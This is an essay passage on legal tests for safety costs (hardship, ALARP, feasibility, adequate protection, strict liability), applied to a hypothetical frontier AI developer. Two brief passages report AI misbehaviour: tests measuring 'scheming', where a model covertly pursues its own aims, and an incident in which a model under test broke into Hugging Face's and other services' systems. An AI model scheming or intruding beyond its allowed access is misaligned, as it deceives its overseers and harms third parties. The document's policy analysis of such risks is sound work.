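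In *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the reading of Title VII that let employers refuse a religious accommodation if it imposed more than a minimal cost. Gerald Groff, an Evangelical Christian mail carrier, refused to work on Sundays after the Postal Service began Sunday deliveries for Amazon. He resigned after repeated discipline and sued. The justices held unanimously that an employer refusing an accommodation must show that it would result in "substantial increased costs in relation to the conduct of its particular ...". Courts should consider the employer's nature, size and operating cost. Effects on co-workers count only if they go on to affect the business, and other employees' hostility to religion does not count.

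An employer must also consider alternatives. It would not be enough to show that forcing Groff's colleagues to work overtime would be too burdensome if they might have swapped shifts voluntarily. The U.S. Supreme Court set no percentage at which a cost becomes substantial and declined to adopt the case law on disability. It sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether the Postal Service had proved hardship.

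### The invented developer pleads hardship

None of these statutes, decisions and commentaries concerns AI safety, so a hardship test can be applied to a frontier developer only by analogy. Suppose a legislature required developers to adopt every effective safeguard unless they could prove undue hardship. The hypothetical developer's three measures cost a combined $59 million a year, about 0.12 per cent of its $50 billion revenue. It would struggle to show that this was a substantial cost in relation to its business. Under the Hand formula, the developer had to adopt only measure A, which costs $1 million.

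Whether the developer must adopt all three measures depends on which version of the test applies. If only its resources matter, as the EEOC believes, it must adopt them all. Under the reasoning in *Vande Zande*, it would probably not have to adopt measure C, which costs fifty times the loss it avoids, and measure B, at four times, would be arguable. An Australian court would weigh the benefit and the developer's finances together, but section 11 gives little indication of what the court would decide.

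The cost of delay would be a more convincing argument than the cost of the measures themselves. If waiting three months to release a model cost the developer a quarter of a year's revenue, the loss would be $12.5 billion, more than 200 times the cost of all three measures. Under Carter's reasoning, though, a developer that ignored a known problem until the week before launch could not use the launch date to show that fixing it had become too expensive.

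The burden of proof is the easiest part of the doctrine to transfer to AI developers. Under a hardship test, unlike in negligence, the developer has to produce its own cost records or risk losing the case. It would also have to let outside experts examine its estimates, and they may find, as Maguire's experts did, that the estimates assume an unnecessarily expensive method.

Those experts could draw on international guidelines for accessible websites, and many people outside SOCOG knew how to build one. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commission Submission* in a case against Hervey Bay City Council argued that building standards, though not binding under the Act, were relevant and persuasive in deciding hardship. AI has fewer settled standards, and few people outside the leading companies have trained a frontier model, so a tribunal might hear only the developer's account of what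 a change in training would cost. In that case, placing the burden of proof on the developer would help only if the tribunal were willing to reject an account that nobody else could check.

### Uncertain benefits and unequal means

Disability law can pay less attention to the size of a benefit because other rules limit what a claimant can ask for. Maguire identified three defects, and fixing each one would plainly help him. An AI safeguard usually reduces the chance of harm to many unknown people, and it may not work. If a court looked only at the developer's means, a rich developer would have to buy any safeguard it could afford, including one that barely reduced the risk. The rule would therefore have to separately require safeguards to be effective, and for rare disasters courts would again face the difficulty of estimating P.

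The reason for the duty differs as well. Disability law aims to give a particular person the same access as everyone else, and a society may think that worth having even when the costs exceed the calculated benefits. AI safety protects people generally, and some of them would prefer a cheaper or more useful model. Keating's standard, which requires every precaution against a significant risk of death unless it would cripple the activity, resembles a hardship test and offers a partial answer. But a developer would dispute whether a risk of 5 in 10,000 a year is significant.

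Earlier requests can also make a later one harder to accommodate. *Cumulative Hardship* (2018) describes a hypothetical employee who needs shorter hours while waiting for a kidney donor. His manager would certainly have agreed if he had been the first in the department to ask, but the department is already falling behind. An AI developer could face the same problem on a larger scale. Measure C costs only 0.1 per cent of revenue, but a thousand measures at that price would consume all of it. A court that judged each measure separately might never find hardship, but if it judged them together, the developer could use up its capacity on poor safeguards and then plead hardship against a good one. A regulator could avoid this by ranking safeguards by the risk they remove per dollar, but that would require much of the same analysis as a cost-benefit test.

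A means-based test also treats equally dangerous developers differently. A second company might have a model with the same risks but revenue of only $100 million. Measure A would cost it 1 per cent of revenue, B 8 per cent and C 50 per cent. It could plausibly plead hardship against C and perhaps against B, although its victims would suffer the same $10 billion loss. The Hand formula would require both companies to adopt A. The difficulty extends beyond this analogy, since some European rules on evaluating AI models also refer to a provider's capacity.

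There is some case for asking more of a rich company, because it can pay for safeguards without closing and may have more users, so its model could harm more people. But a criminal who wants help with a computer worm needs only one capable model and could choose one from a company that could not afford safeguards. For severe risks, a legislature could set a minimum that every developer must meet and allow a hardship defence only for requirements above that minimum. A developer that could not afford the minimum would have to stop, as Lord Reid thought a cricket club should if it could not play without creating a substantial risk.

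## Safety regulation that requires risk as low as reasonably practicable

British safety law holds rich and poor companies to the same standard, so under ALARP an employer cannot cite a lack of money as a reason to refuse a safety measure. The rule applies to building sites, chemical works and nuclear power stations. It requires more than the Hand formula does, and regulators have put numbers on parts of the comparison between cost and risk that judges usually leave unquantified.

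### Gross disproportion

The test goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when an underground roadway gave way. The law excused the mine's owner if preventing the danger had not been "reasonably practicable", and the Court of Appeal had to decide what those words meant. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, summarises the ruling as allowing an employer to reject a practicable measure only if the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. *Examples of ALARA/ALARP in the UK nuclear sector* (Croft, 2021) quotes a wording of the test that also requires the employer to prove the disproportion.

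The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 applies the same limit to all employers in Great Britain, who must protect their workers and anyone else their work may endanger "so far as is reasonably practicable". In the part of the Act that protects the public, courts have read "risk" to mean the possibility of danger, so an employer can break the law before anyone gets hurt. HSE can order improvements or stop dangerous work, and its prosecutions led to more than 300 convictions in 2024/25. A negligence claim against the invented developer could fail without proof that measure A would have prevented a particular incident, but a similar rule for AI would not require that proof.

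The European Commission argued that the British wording limited employers' responsibility too much, because a 1989 directive made them responsible for all harm at work except the results of exceptional or unforeseeable events. The European Court of Justice dismissed the case in *Commission v United Kingdom* (2007). It held that the directive did not require liability without fault and that the Commission had not shown that the British wording failed to meet the directive's requirements.

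### Three bands of risk

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) used three bands of risk to address how much risk is too much, which a duty to reduce risk does not define. It applied the bands first to nuclear power stations in 1988 and then to every industry in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001).

| Band | One person's yearly risk of death | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue |
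| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk until it is ALARP |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, though the legal duty remains |

HSE says it still uses this framework unchanged. The figures are guidelines, and the upper limits rarely matter in practice. In 1999/2000, about 1 construction worker in 21,000 died at work, a rate about one-twentieth of the limit. HSE sometimes acts on risks in the lowest band too. Gas incidents killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year, but HSE still took action against landlords who endangered tenants by skipping cheap safety checks.

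HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The limit comes from a study of the chemical and fuel installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Ministers judged the risk there to be just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the limit may not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

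A frontier AI model could meet the limit for individual risk and still exceed the limit for multiple deaths. Suppose that the invented developer's incident would kill 1,000 people somewhere in a country of 300 million and, with no safeguards, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. Each person's risk of dying in it is then 1 in 300 million a year, far inside the lowest band. Under the limit for multiple deaths, if it applied, the same model would be in the unacceptable band, because the incident's expected frequency is five times what is permitted. A regulator that looked only at individual risk would miss most of what people fear from these systems.

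### What a prevented death is worth, and which costs count

HSE valued each prevented death at about £1 million in 2001 prices. This means that an average person would pay about £10 to cut their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, so 100,000 such people would together pay £1 million to prevent one expected death. HSE doubled the value for deaths from cancer because it thought people would pay more to avoid them.

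The value rises with living standards. Under HSE's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, it rises by about 2 per cent a year above inflation, and the pipeline operators' association UKOPA revised the value it uses in *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026). The Department for Transport's figure for road deaths, on which HSE based its own, now exceeds £2 million. At £2 million a death, measure A's effect on an incident that kills 1,000 people would be worth £1 million a year for the lives alone, more than the measure's $1 million cost.

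An employer may count the cost of buying, running and maintaining a safety measure, along with lost production. It must leave out the extra cost of a "deluxe" version where a standard one would do, and subtract savings such as less damage to property. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over nuclear safety from HSE, also lets operators count lost profit. Its guide *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* limits this to the extra loss, so if a power station would have shut for maintenance anyway, the operator can count only the additional days. Likewise, an AI developer could count three months of lost sales only if the safety work alone delayed the launch by that long.

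Costs and risks outside the employer's control do not count. HSE gives the example of a railway that must spend more on safety and raise its fares. Some passengers may then drive instead, which is more dangerous, but the railway cannot use their deaths as an argument against the measure. HSE thinks the government could properly consider those deaths. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not defend a weak safeguard by predicting that a stricter one would drive users to a more careless rival. Perry would want the developer to count its users' losses from a model that refuses too much, but it could do so only where those losses led to lost sales.

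### Good practice before arithmetic

In the great majority of cases, according to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, inspectors can judge whether a risk is ALARP without calculating costs and benefits, by referring to established good practice that regulators and industry have already discussed and agreed. HSE assumes that the people who adopted the practice balanced cost and risk correctly at the time. It does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as an employer's only argument, or as a reason to undermine existing standards.

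ONR ranks sources of good practice by the weight they would probably carry in court. Officially approved codes come first, followed by regulators' guidance, other written standards and then unwritten industry custom. Good practice means practice that satisfies the law, which may fall short of the best practice in use. Employers can choose another method if it also reduces the risk to an ALARP level. Regulators can reject a practice that has become inadequate, much as Judge Learned Hand held that courts could find a whole industry careless.

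Standards can also rise faster than the danger justifies. In the UK Government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), a taskforce complained that under ALARP, each new plant's precautions sometimes become the minimum for the next. In one of its cases, inspectors assessing a Japanese-designed reactor cited a limit on lifting fuel at Sizewell B, a British station of a different type. One proposed alternative to the reactor's design needed a 230-metre ramp. The inspectors eventually accepted the original design, after much delay and expense. The taskforce also blamed companies for adding precautions rather than arguing with the regulator. It chose its cases to support reform, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens. Still, AI developers could have the same reason to give in if arguing would delay a launch.

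### How many times the benefit

When an employer does calculate, it divides the cost of a measure by its benefit. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views, states the rule as a formula. A measure is not worth doing for the risk it removes if

cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

No court has set the factor. The best-known figures come from the public inquiry into Sizewell B, which reported in 1987. John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, about 2 for low risks to the public and about 10 for high risks to the public. HSE's nuclear inspectors adopted these as a starting point, but HSE has no formula for deciding when disproportion becomes gross and leaves that to judgement in each case.

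The hypothetical developer's measures A, B and C have ratios of 0.2, 4 and 50. With a factor of 3, it must adopt only A, as under the Hand formula. With a factor of 10, it must adopt A and B. C would become compulsory only with a factor of 50 or more, which is far above anything suggested at Sizewell. Whether the developer must adopt B therefore depends on whether the regulator regards the risk as high. Since A has already halved that risk, the developer would argue for a lower factor for B.

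The result also depends on how the developer groups its measures. Together, the three cost 7.4 times their benefit. If they are judged as a package, a regulator using a factor of 10 could demand all three, including C, while a developer facing a factor of 3 could refuse all three, including A. ONR guards against this by telling companies to consider partial measures and combinations, starting from the safest option.

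Any factor above 1 requires some spending that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject. The paper *ALARP—What does it really mean?* set out to resolve this conflict. An economist would ask whether the $8 million for measure B could prevent more harm elsewhere. HSE defends the bias as erring on the side of safety, which is most persuasive where nobody knows the probabilities well. The bias also brings the law a little closer to Keating's view that a company should not weigh its own savings equally against other people's lives.

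The factor has long been used, but its legal basis is less secure than that suggests. Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* reports that a Supreme Court judgment in *Baker v Quantum* (2011) called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. Lawyers disagree about whether that remark binds other courts. The nuclear taskforce recommended replacing the test with one of plain proportionality, which would also consider whether a measure might prevent a desirable activity. In its response, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026), the UK Government promised to clarify how proportionality applies to nuclear safety and to have experts review how regulators interpret tolerable risk. Ministers expect to complete all the reforms by the end of 2027, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*.

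If plain proportionality meant a factor close to 1, the developer would not have to adopt measure B even when the risk is high. A legislature that borrowed ALARP for AI should therefore write the factor into the law, or at least state which way the test is biased.

### Proposals to use ALARP for AI

The 1974 Act already applies to some uses of AI. According to the minutes of a January 2026 board meeting, HSE (2026) holds that employers must manage the risks AI poses in their workplaces. The regulator is still developing its approach, and its statements concern companies that use AI rather than those that train frontier models.

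*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal for those developers. It starts from the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since added them to their safety frameworks. Under ALARP, a company must use its safety case to answer two questions that ONR puts to nuclear operators: what more could the company do to reduce the risk, and why should it not do it?

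Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers mostly write these arguments for a finished model, based on tests before release, whereas engineers in other industries begin during design. The timing affects cost as well as quality. Leaving material about biological weapons out of the training data may be affordable before training starts, but once the model exists, the same step could mean training it again. A developer that waits until then will find far fewer measures reasonably practicable. Under Carter's reasoning in the Sydney Olympics case, though, it could not use its own delay as an excuse.

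Feakins and colleagues also think ALARP helps when a possible harm is so severe that the risk appears infinite, as when a model has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction. They argue that ALARP would still let a developer release the model once further precautions became grossly disproportionate to the improvement they brought.

If the loss is infinite, any reduction in its probability has an infinite benefit, so no finite cost can be disproportionate to it, whether the disproportion factor is 3 or 10. ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) helps only because inspectors usually avoid multiplying probability by loss and rely on good practice and reasoned judgement. Someone still has to decide whether a safeguard is good enough, and the principle provides no method for doing so.

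*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) makes a narrower proposal and shows how the calculation works where the data are good. Its example is a model trained to find defects in X-ray images of welds. In 246 test images, the model passed 9 of the 169 defective welds as sound. The researchers, some of them from HSE, compared the model with a human inspector, whom they assumed to be perfect, and with a hybrid in which the inspector checked only the images where the model reported a serious defect. The hybrid cost about £44 an image for sound welds, against £350 for the inspector, but £3,441 for cracked welds, against £1,350, because a missed crack could lead to an expensive failure. Assuming defects were spread evenly across the three types studied, the hybrid was cheaper overall if more than about 84.5 per cent of welds were sound.

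They then calculated that further testing of the model on 100 images of welds with one type of defect would be worth at most £5,107. They treat the model's risk as ALARP once more testing would cost more than it saves, which amounts to a disproportion factor of 1. A factor of 3 would raise the limit to about £15,300. Their method puts a price on finding out about a danger, so a regulator could use it against a developer that chooses not to investigate. But it needs a count of the model's errors and an estimate of what each one costs, which are both available for welds. The developer of a model that millions of people use for unforeseen purposes would have neither for the incidents that matter most.

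### Unsettled practice and uncertain figures

ALARP is easy to apply in most industries because good practice settles what is required in most cases, but frontier AI has little established good practice. Feakins and colleagues say that among the most significant obstacles to safety cases for advanced AI is the lack of established standards from which a developer could derive its safety requirements. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that most standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose models, that scientists have not reached a stable consensus, and that some emerging safety practices may undermine established risk management methods.

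This objection is serious but probably temporary. ONR also regulates novel designs. For these, it treats existing practice as a starting point and demands a more detailed argument from the operator. An AI regulator could begin with a list of precautions that several leading developers already take and require any company that omits one to explain why. It would have to revise the list often, and it would need enough expertise of its own to notice when the developers' shared precautions were inadequate.

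The lack of credible risk figures will be harder to fix. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of a rare accident partly from the known failure rates of components. Feakins and colleagues expect many such quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI, whose behaviour is far less predictable. They cite work by OpenAI and the AI testing organisation Apollo Research that reduced the risk of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. Those figures describe how often models misbehaved in tests. To convert them into a yearly chance of disaster, analysts would need to know how often situations like those in the tests arise in real use, and how often misbehaviour in them leads to serious harm.

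A large disproportion factor partly compensates for inaccurate estimates. The Hand formula requires measure A only if its estimated benefit is less than five times too high, while a factor of 10 raises that limit to fifty times. Even with that factor, measure B is no longer required if its estimated benefit is more than two and a half times too high. HSE tells employers to vary their assumptions and see whether the answer changes. The answer often would not change for cheap AI safeguards, but a developer could usually find a plausible assumption that excused it from adopting expensive ones.

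### The need for an upper limit

ALARP alone can permit a very dangerous activity if making it safer would cost too much. ONR acknowledges that a risk can be ALARP and still be unacceptable. British regulators therefore combine the legal duty with the bands, and a law that copied only the duty would leave out half of the system.

With a disproportion factor of 10, the hypothetical developer needs only measures A and B, which leave about a 1 in 3,300 chance of the incident each year. If the incident would kill at least 50 people, that is still above HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000. Measure C brings the chance down to exactly 1 in 5,000. An upper limit would therefore require the developer either to adopt C, even though it costs fifty times the loss it avoids, or to stop the activity. Where the possible harm is very large, the limit could easily affect what the developer must do more than the disproportion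 factor does.

But applying the limit requires the same uncertain probabilities. A developer that cannot tell a chance of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000 cannot show whether its model meets the limit. The problem is worse for larger disasters. If a regulator tightened HSE's limit in proportion to the number of deaths, an incident that killed 5,000 people would have to be rarer than 1 in 500,000 a year, and no test of a new model could establish that. The regulator would have to decide what to do without that evidence. If it placed the burden of proof on the developer, the model would stay unreleased.

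Someone with public authority would also have to choose the figure. Ministers accepted the risk at Canvey Island after Parliament discussed it. The nuclear taskforce wants the government, rather than the regulator, to define tolerable risk, because that depends on how society values the benefits. HSE's limit for accidents with multiple deaths applies to one site at a time. Five frontier developers that each just met it would together create about a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an accident each year, so the government would need to set a limit for the whole industry and then divide it among the companies.

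## Rules under which cost counts for little or nothing

An upper limit on risk can force a developer to adopt a measure that costs fifty times the loss it avoids. Other laws also do not weigh a safeguard's cost against its benefit. American workplace law requires whatever is feasible, American nuclear law requires a basic level of protection regardless of cost, and strict liability makes a company pay for harm it caused, however much care it took. Cost still affects the outcome under each of these rules, but at a different point.

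### A significant risk, then whatever is feasible

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires exposure limits for toxic materials in American workplaces to ensure, "to the extent feasible", that no employee suffers material impairment of health, even after a working life of exposure. This feasibility standard requires whatever protection is technically and economically possible, without weighing its cost against its benefit.

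In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures, and OSHA presumed that no level of a carcinogen was safe unless proven otherwise. The new limit required about $266 million in investment and would have reduced exposure for about 35,000 workers. Refineries that produced benzene would have spent $82,000 up front per worker protected.

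The Supreme Court rejected the limit in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality, reasoned that a workplace can be safe without being risk-free, so OSHA must first find a significant risk to workers. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance that regularly inhaling petrol vapour will be fatal might well be. Industry witnesses had estimated that benzene at existing levels would kill at most two of 30,000 workers every six years, or about 1 in 90,000 a year. Stevens did not decide whether that risk was significant, but he faulted OSHA for treating the size of the risk as irrelevant.

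OSHA had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, whereas under ALARP the employer has to justify doing less. Stevens did let the agency rely on cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, and require medical tests at exposures below the limit to check whether the limit was low enough. An AI regulator would need similar latitude for incidents that have never happened, because there are no past victims to count.

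The benzene decision left open whether a limit on a significant risk must also be worth its cost. Justice Powell thought it must, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Industrial Union Dept. AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst.* A year later, in a case about cotton dust, the court decided that such a limit need not be worth its cost.

Cotton dust causes byssinosis, or brown lung, which is irreversible in its worst form. At least 35,000 current and retired mill workers, about 1 in 12, had the most disabling form. OSHA limited dust in yarn manufacturing to 200 micrograms per cubic metre and expected that 13 per cent of yarn workers would still develop at least a mild form. The industry's proposed limit of 500 micrograms would have raised that to 25 per cent. The textile companies argued that OSHA had to show a reasonable relationship between the costs and benefits of its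 limit.

In *American Textile Mfrs. Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981), Justice Brennan relied on the dictionary definition of "feasible" as "capable of being done". He therefore held that Congress had itself balanced costs against benefits, by putting workers' health above every consideration except those that make protecting it unachievable. If a cost-benefit analysis favoured a limit of 1,000 micrograms but 500 was feasible, OSHA had to choose 500.

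Cost still mattered to whether a limit was economically feasible. OSHA put the total cost at $656.5 million and found that some marginal employers might close but that the industry would survive. It took its main estimate of engineering costs from a study by the industry's representatives, though it thought the estimate was too high. OSHA could not produce a better one because the industry had refused to release more of its data, and Brennan held that using the estimate was reasonable. An AI regulator may often have to rely on developers' figures in the same way.

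A feasibility standard would require the hypothetical developer to adopt measures A, B and C, because it can carry out all three and easily afford them. If the benzene threshold also applied, the regulator could demand C only after finding that the risk remaining after B, 3 in 10,000 a year, was still significant. If it could not make that finding, the inquiry would end. According to a Department of Justice court filing, OSHA declined to lower exposure limits for cottonseed mills because it had too little evidence of a significant risk there, even though medical experts agreed that the dust was more than a nuisance.

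The smaller developer would have to spend 59 per cent of its $100 million revenue on the same three measures. It could plead hardship under a rule modelled on disability law, but not under the cotton dust decision if the rest of the industry could comply and survive.

A feasibility standard sets no upper limit on the risk that remains. Congress chose the feasibility wording partly because Senator Dominick feared that a stricter version would require the government to ban dangerous occupations. If no known safeguard could contain a dangerous model, a feasibility standard would let the developer release the model after taking every feasible precaution. The standard may also discourage research into safeguards, because a developer that invents an expensive one shows that it is feasible and may then have to adopt it.

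### Adequate protection at any price

The US Atomic Energy Act sets a minimum level of safety by requiring the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to ensure "adequate protection" of public health and safety. In 1985 the NRC adopted a rule on backfitting, or changing the design, equipment or procedures of a plant that already has a licence. The rule generally allowed the NRC to order a change only if the change would substantially increase protection and its benefits would justify its cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued, arguing that the NRC could never consider cost when deciding on a backfit.

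Judge Mikva, in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), read the Act as having two tiers. The NRC must decide what adequate protection requires and impose it on every plant, regardless of cost. Adequate protection is not absolute protection, so further improvements will always be possible, and the NRC may subject these to a strict cost-benefit analysis. Mikva struck down the 1985 rule because the NRC's explanation of it let cost influence what counted as adequate. The NRC rewrote the rule, and the court upheld the new version in 1989 (*Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*, Environmental Law Reporter).

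*§ 50.109 Backfitting*, in the Code of Federal Regulations as of July 2026, exempts from the cost test any decision that defines or redefines adequate protection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission may use cost to choose between two methods only if both achieve adequate protection. For improvements beyond that level, the factors it considers include the cost of shutting down the plant during the work and whether added complexity would make the plant less safe.

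Two NRC orders show how a requirement's tier determines whether the agency must justify its cost. In 2012, after the Fukushima accident, the NRC ordered some plants to install hardened vents, which relieve pressure inside a reactor's containment. It classed these vents as necessary for adequate protection, so it did not have to justify their cost. In 2013 it ordered vents that would also work during a severe accident. It classed these as an enhancement and justified their cost with a quantitative and qualitative analysis.

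The classification would matter as much for the invented developer. If a regulator decided that adequate protection meant a yearly risk of no more than 5 in 10,000, A would be enough. The developer would then have to adopt B only if it passed a cost-benefit test, which it would fail because it costs four times the loss it avoids. If the regulator chose 4 in 10,000 instead, the developer would have to adopt B as well, whatever it cost. An official who thought B too expensive could keep it optional by choosing 5 in 10,000, and a court would find that motive hard to detect. A legislature could make this harder to do by requiring the regulator to publish its reasons for the figure before anyone estimated the cost of meeting it.

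In July 2026 the NRC proposed deleting the duty to keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable" without changing specific exposure limits, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). A plant that met the limits would have less reason to reduce exposure further. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) describes another proposal, which would set thresholds for design changes that the NRC initiates under some of its licensing rules.

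### How cost returned to a technology standard

A statute can be worded as strictly as the workplace law and still permit cost-benefit analysis. The Clean Water Act requires power plants' cooling water intakes to reflect the "best technology available for minimizing adverse environmental impact". The intakes of more than 500 large plants were trapping or sucking in over 3.4 billion fish and other aquatic organisms a year. Closed-cycle cooling, which reuses the water, could have cut the resulting deaths by up to 98 per cent, at a cost of about $3.5 billion a year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) instead required plants to cut deaths among fish and shellfish trapped against intake screens by 80 to 95 per cent, which would cost $389 million a year. A plant could get an exemption if its costs would significantly exceed the benefits.

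Environmental groups argued that "minimizing" meant reducing harm as far as the industry could afford. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Entergy Corp. v. Riverkeeper, Inc.* (2009), Justice Scalia replied that the word allows for degrees. The same Act calls for the "drastic minimization of paperwork", and "drastic" would be redundant if minimizing always meant cutting to the lowest possible level. He added that the "best" technology could also mean the one that produces a benefit most efficiently. The cotton dust decision had held only that OSHA was not required to compare costs with benefits, which did not mean that the EPA was forbidden to do so.

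In *Entergy*, even the environmental groups conceded that the Act did not require an industry to spend billions to save one more fish. Justice Scalia took this as an admission that some comparison of costs and benefits was allowed. Justice Stevens dissented. A Harvard Law Review survey, *The Supreme Court — Leading Cases* (2009), cites a scholar's argument that an earlier ruling on air quality rested partly on a presumption against considering cost when a statute is ambiguous. That presumption is hard to defend after *Entergy*.

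The EPA valued the measurable benefits of its rule at $83 million a year and accepted costs about 4.7 times as high, although it put no figure on the value people place on fish they never catch. A regulator that accepted a similar ratio for AI could require measure B, which costs four times its benefit, but would struggle to justify C.

The decision relied on *Chevron*, a precedent requiring courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024 but left earlier decisions based on it in place. A court interpreting a new AI law that required the "best available safeguards" would now decide for itself whether cost mattered. Legislators who want to exclude cost should therefore say so expressly.

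### "As far as possible" in European device law

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", which its first annex defines as the most they can be reduced without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio. A manufacturer may therefore reject a precaution that makes a device less useful to patients, but the definition contains no exception for one that costs too much.

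The EU's 2017 medical device regulation requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible" and does not let them plead expense, as employers can under ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable). The older directives also required reduction "as far as possible". The annexes to the 2012 European edition of ISO 14971, the standard for managing device risks, interpreted this as leaving no room for economic considerations, and so stated that manufacturers should not rely on the economic part of ALARP. Cost can still matter indirectly, because precautions under the 2017 regulation are judged against the generally acknowledged state of the art, and a precaution too expensive for any manufacturer to adopt is unlikely to become part of it.

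For the invented model, the device rule would require A, B and C, because their only burden is money. The rule is harder to apply to the version of A that makes the model refuse legitimate requests, which would lose users $6 million a year while avoiding $5 million of expected harm. If the regulator subtracted risk from benefit, this version would make matters $1 million worse. If the regulator divided benefit by risk, as the word "ratio" implies, this version would almost double the result, because it would halve expected harm and hardly change benefits of at least $50 billion. A law that borrowed this wording for AI would need to specify which calculation to use.

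The regulation also requires the remaining risks to be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to patients. This adds a test of the whole activity to device law's duty to reduce risk, so an unsafe device cannot pass merely because nobody knows how to make it safer.

### Strict liability and the developer's own sum

Under strict liability, a court doesn't have to ask what a safeguard would have cost. The developer pays for any harm the rule covers, so it has its own reason to compare the cost of each precaution with the compensation it expects that precaution to save.

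| Measures adopted | Yearly safety cost | Expected yearly compensation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| A | $1 million | $5 million | $6 million |
| A and B | $9 million | $3 million | $12 million |
| A, B and C | $59 million | $2 million | $61 million |

The cheapest choice is A alone, which is also what the Hand formula requires. Strict liability therefore produces no more safety than a negligence rule applied by a perfectly informed court, but it makes the developer, instead of the victims, bear the loss if the incident happens despite A. The calculation assumes that the developer knows the probabilities and could pay the full $10 billion.

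Strict liability has its main advantage when courts are imperfectly informed, as real courts are. Under strict liability, if the developer had underestimated the chance of the incident and left out A, learning the true figure would lead it to adopt A and cut its expected yearly costs from $10 million to $6 million. A thorough investigation is therefore worth up to $4 million a year to the developer, whereas under negligence it may be better off not investigating.

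### The case for calling frontier AI abnormally dangerous

American courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. In *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argued that courts should treat frontier AI development the same way. Courts judging negligence seldom ask whether an activity was worth its risk, so he expects them to ask whether an AI developer ran the standard tests, but not whether it should have built the model at all. Because nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, a developer could follow every best practice and still release something very dangerous. Weil would make it pay for any harm that resulted, so that it would have reason to wait until safety methods improved.

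In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Keith Porcaro (2026) also argues for strict liability, citing a recent incident. A model that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and several other services, and OpenAI did not realise for nearly a week that it was responsible. Porcaro argues that no safeguard can eliminate such risks, and that strict liability would spare judges and juries from interpreting cutting-edge research to decide what care was reasonable.

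The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, had published a model bill for American states a few days earlier. The bill, drafted by Alex Tsalidis (2026) as the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), it covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and capable of causing such harm. The harm must include at least one of the following, in a single event or over any twelve months:

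- the deaths of 100 or more people
- serious injury to 500 or more
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- property damage of $1 billion or more.

Under the bill, a developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted on its own. If it published a model's weights, it would remain liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by other people's versions. The bill also voids contracts that force other companies to cover a frontier developer's liability. It exempts users and companies that only deploy a model, whereas Porcaro suggests a user might share liability with the company hosting it.

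The bill adds nothing below those thresholds, so the victims of an incident that killed 90 people and destroyed $900 million of property would usually have to prove negligence or a defective product. The institute's companion bill for product claims, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), would classify frontier models as products and list factors for deciding whether one is defective.

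### Objections to strict liability

One objection is that frontier AI may not fit the legal category. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally reserved it for risks of physical harm, and much of the damage from hacking is financial. Courts also ask whether an activity is in common use. Using AI is now common, but training frontier models is not, so the answer depends on which activity a court considers.

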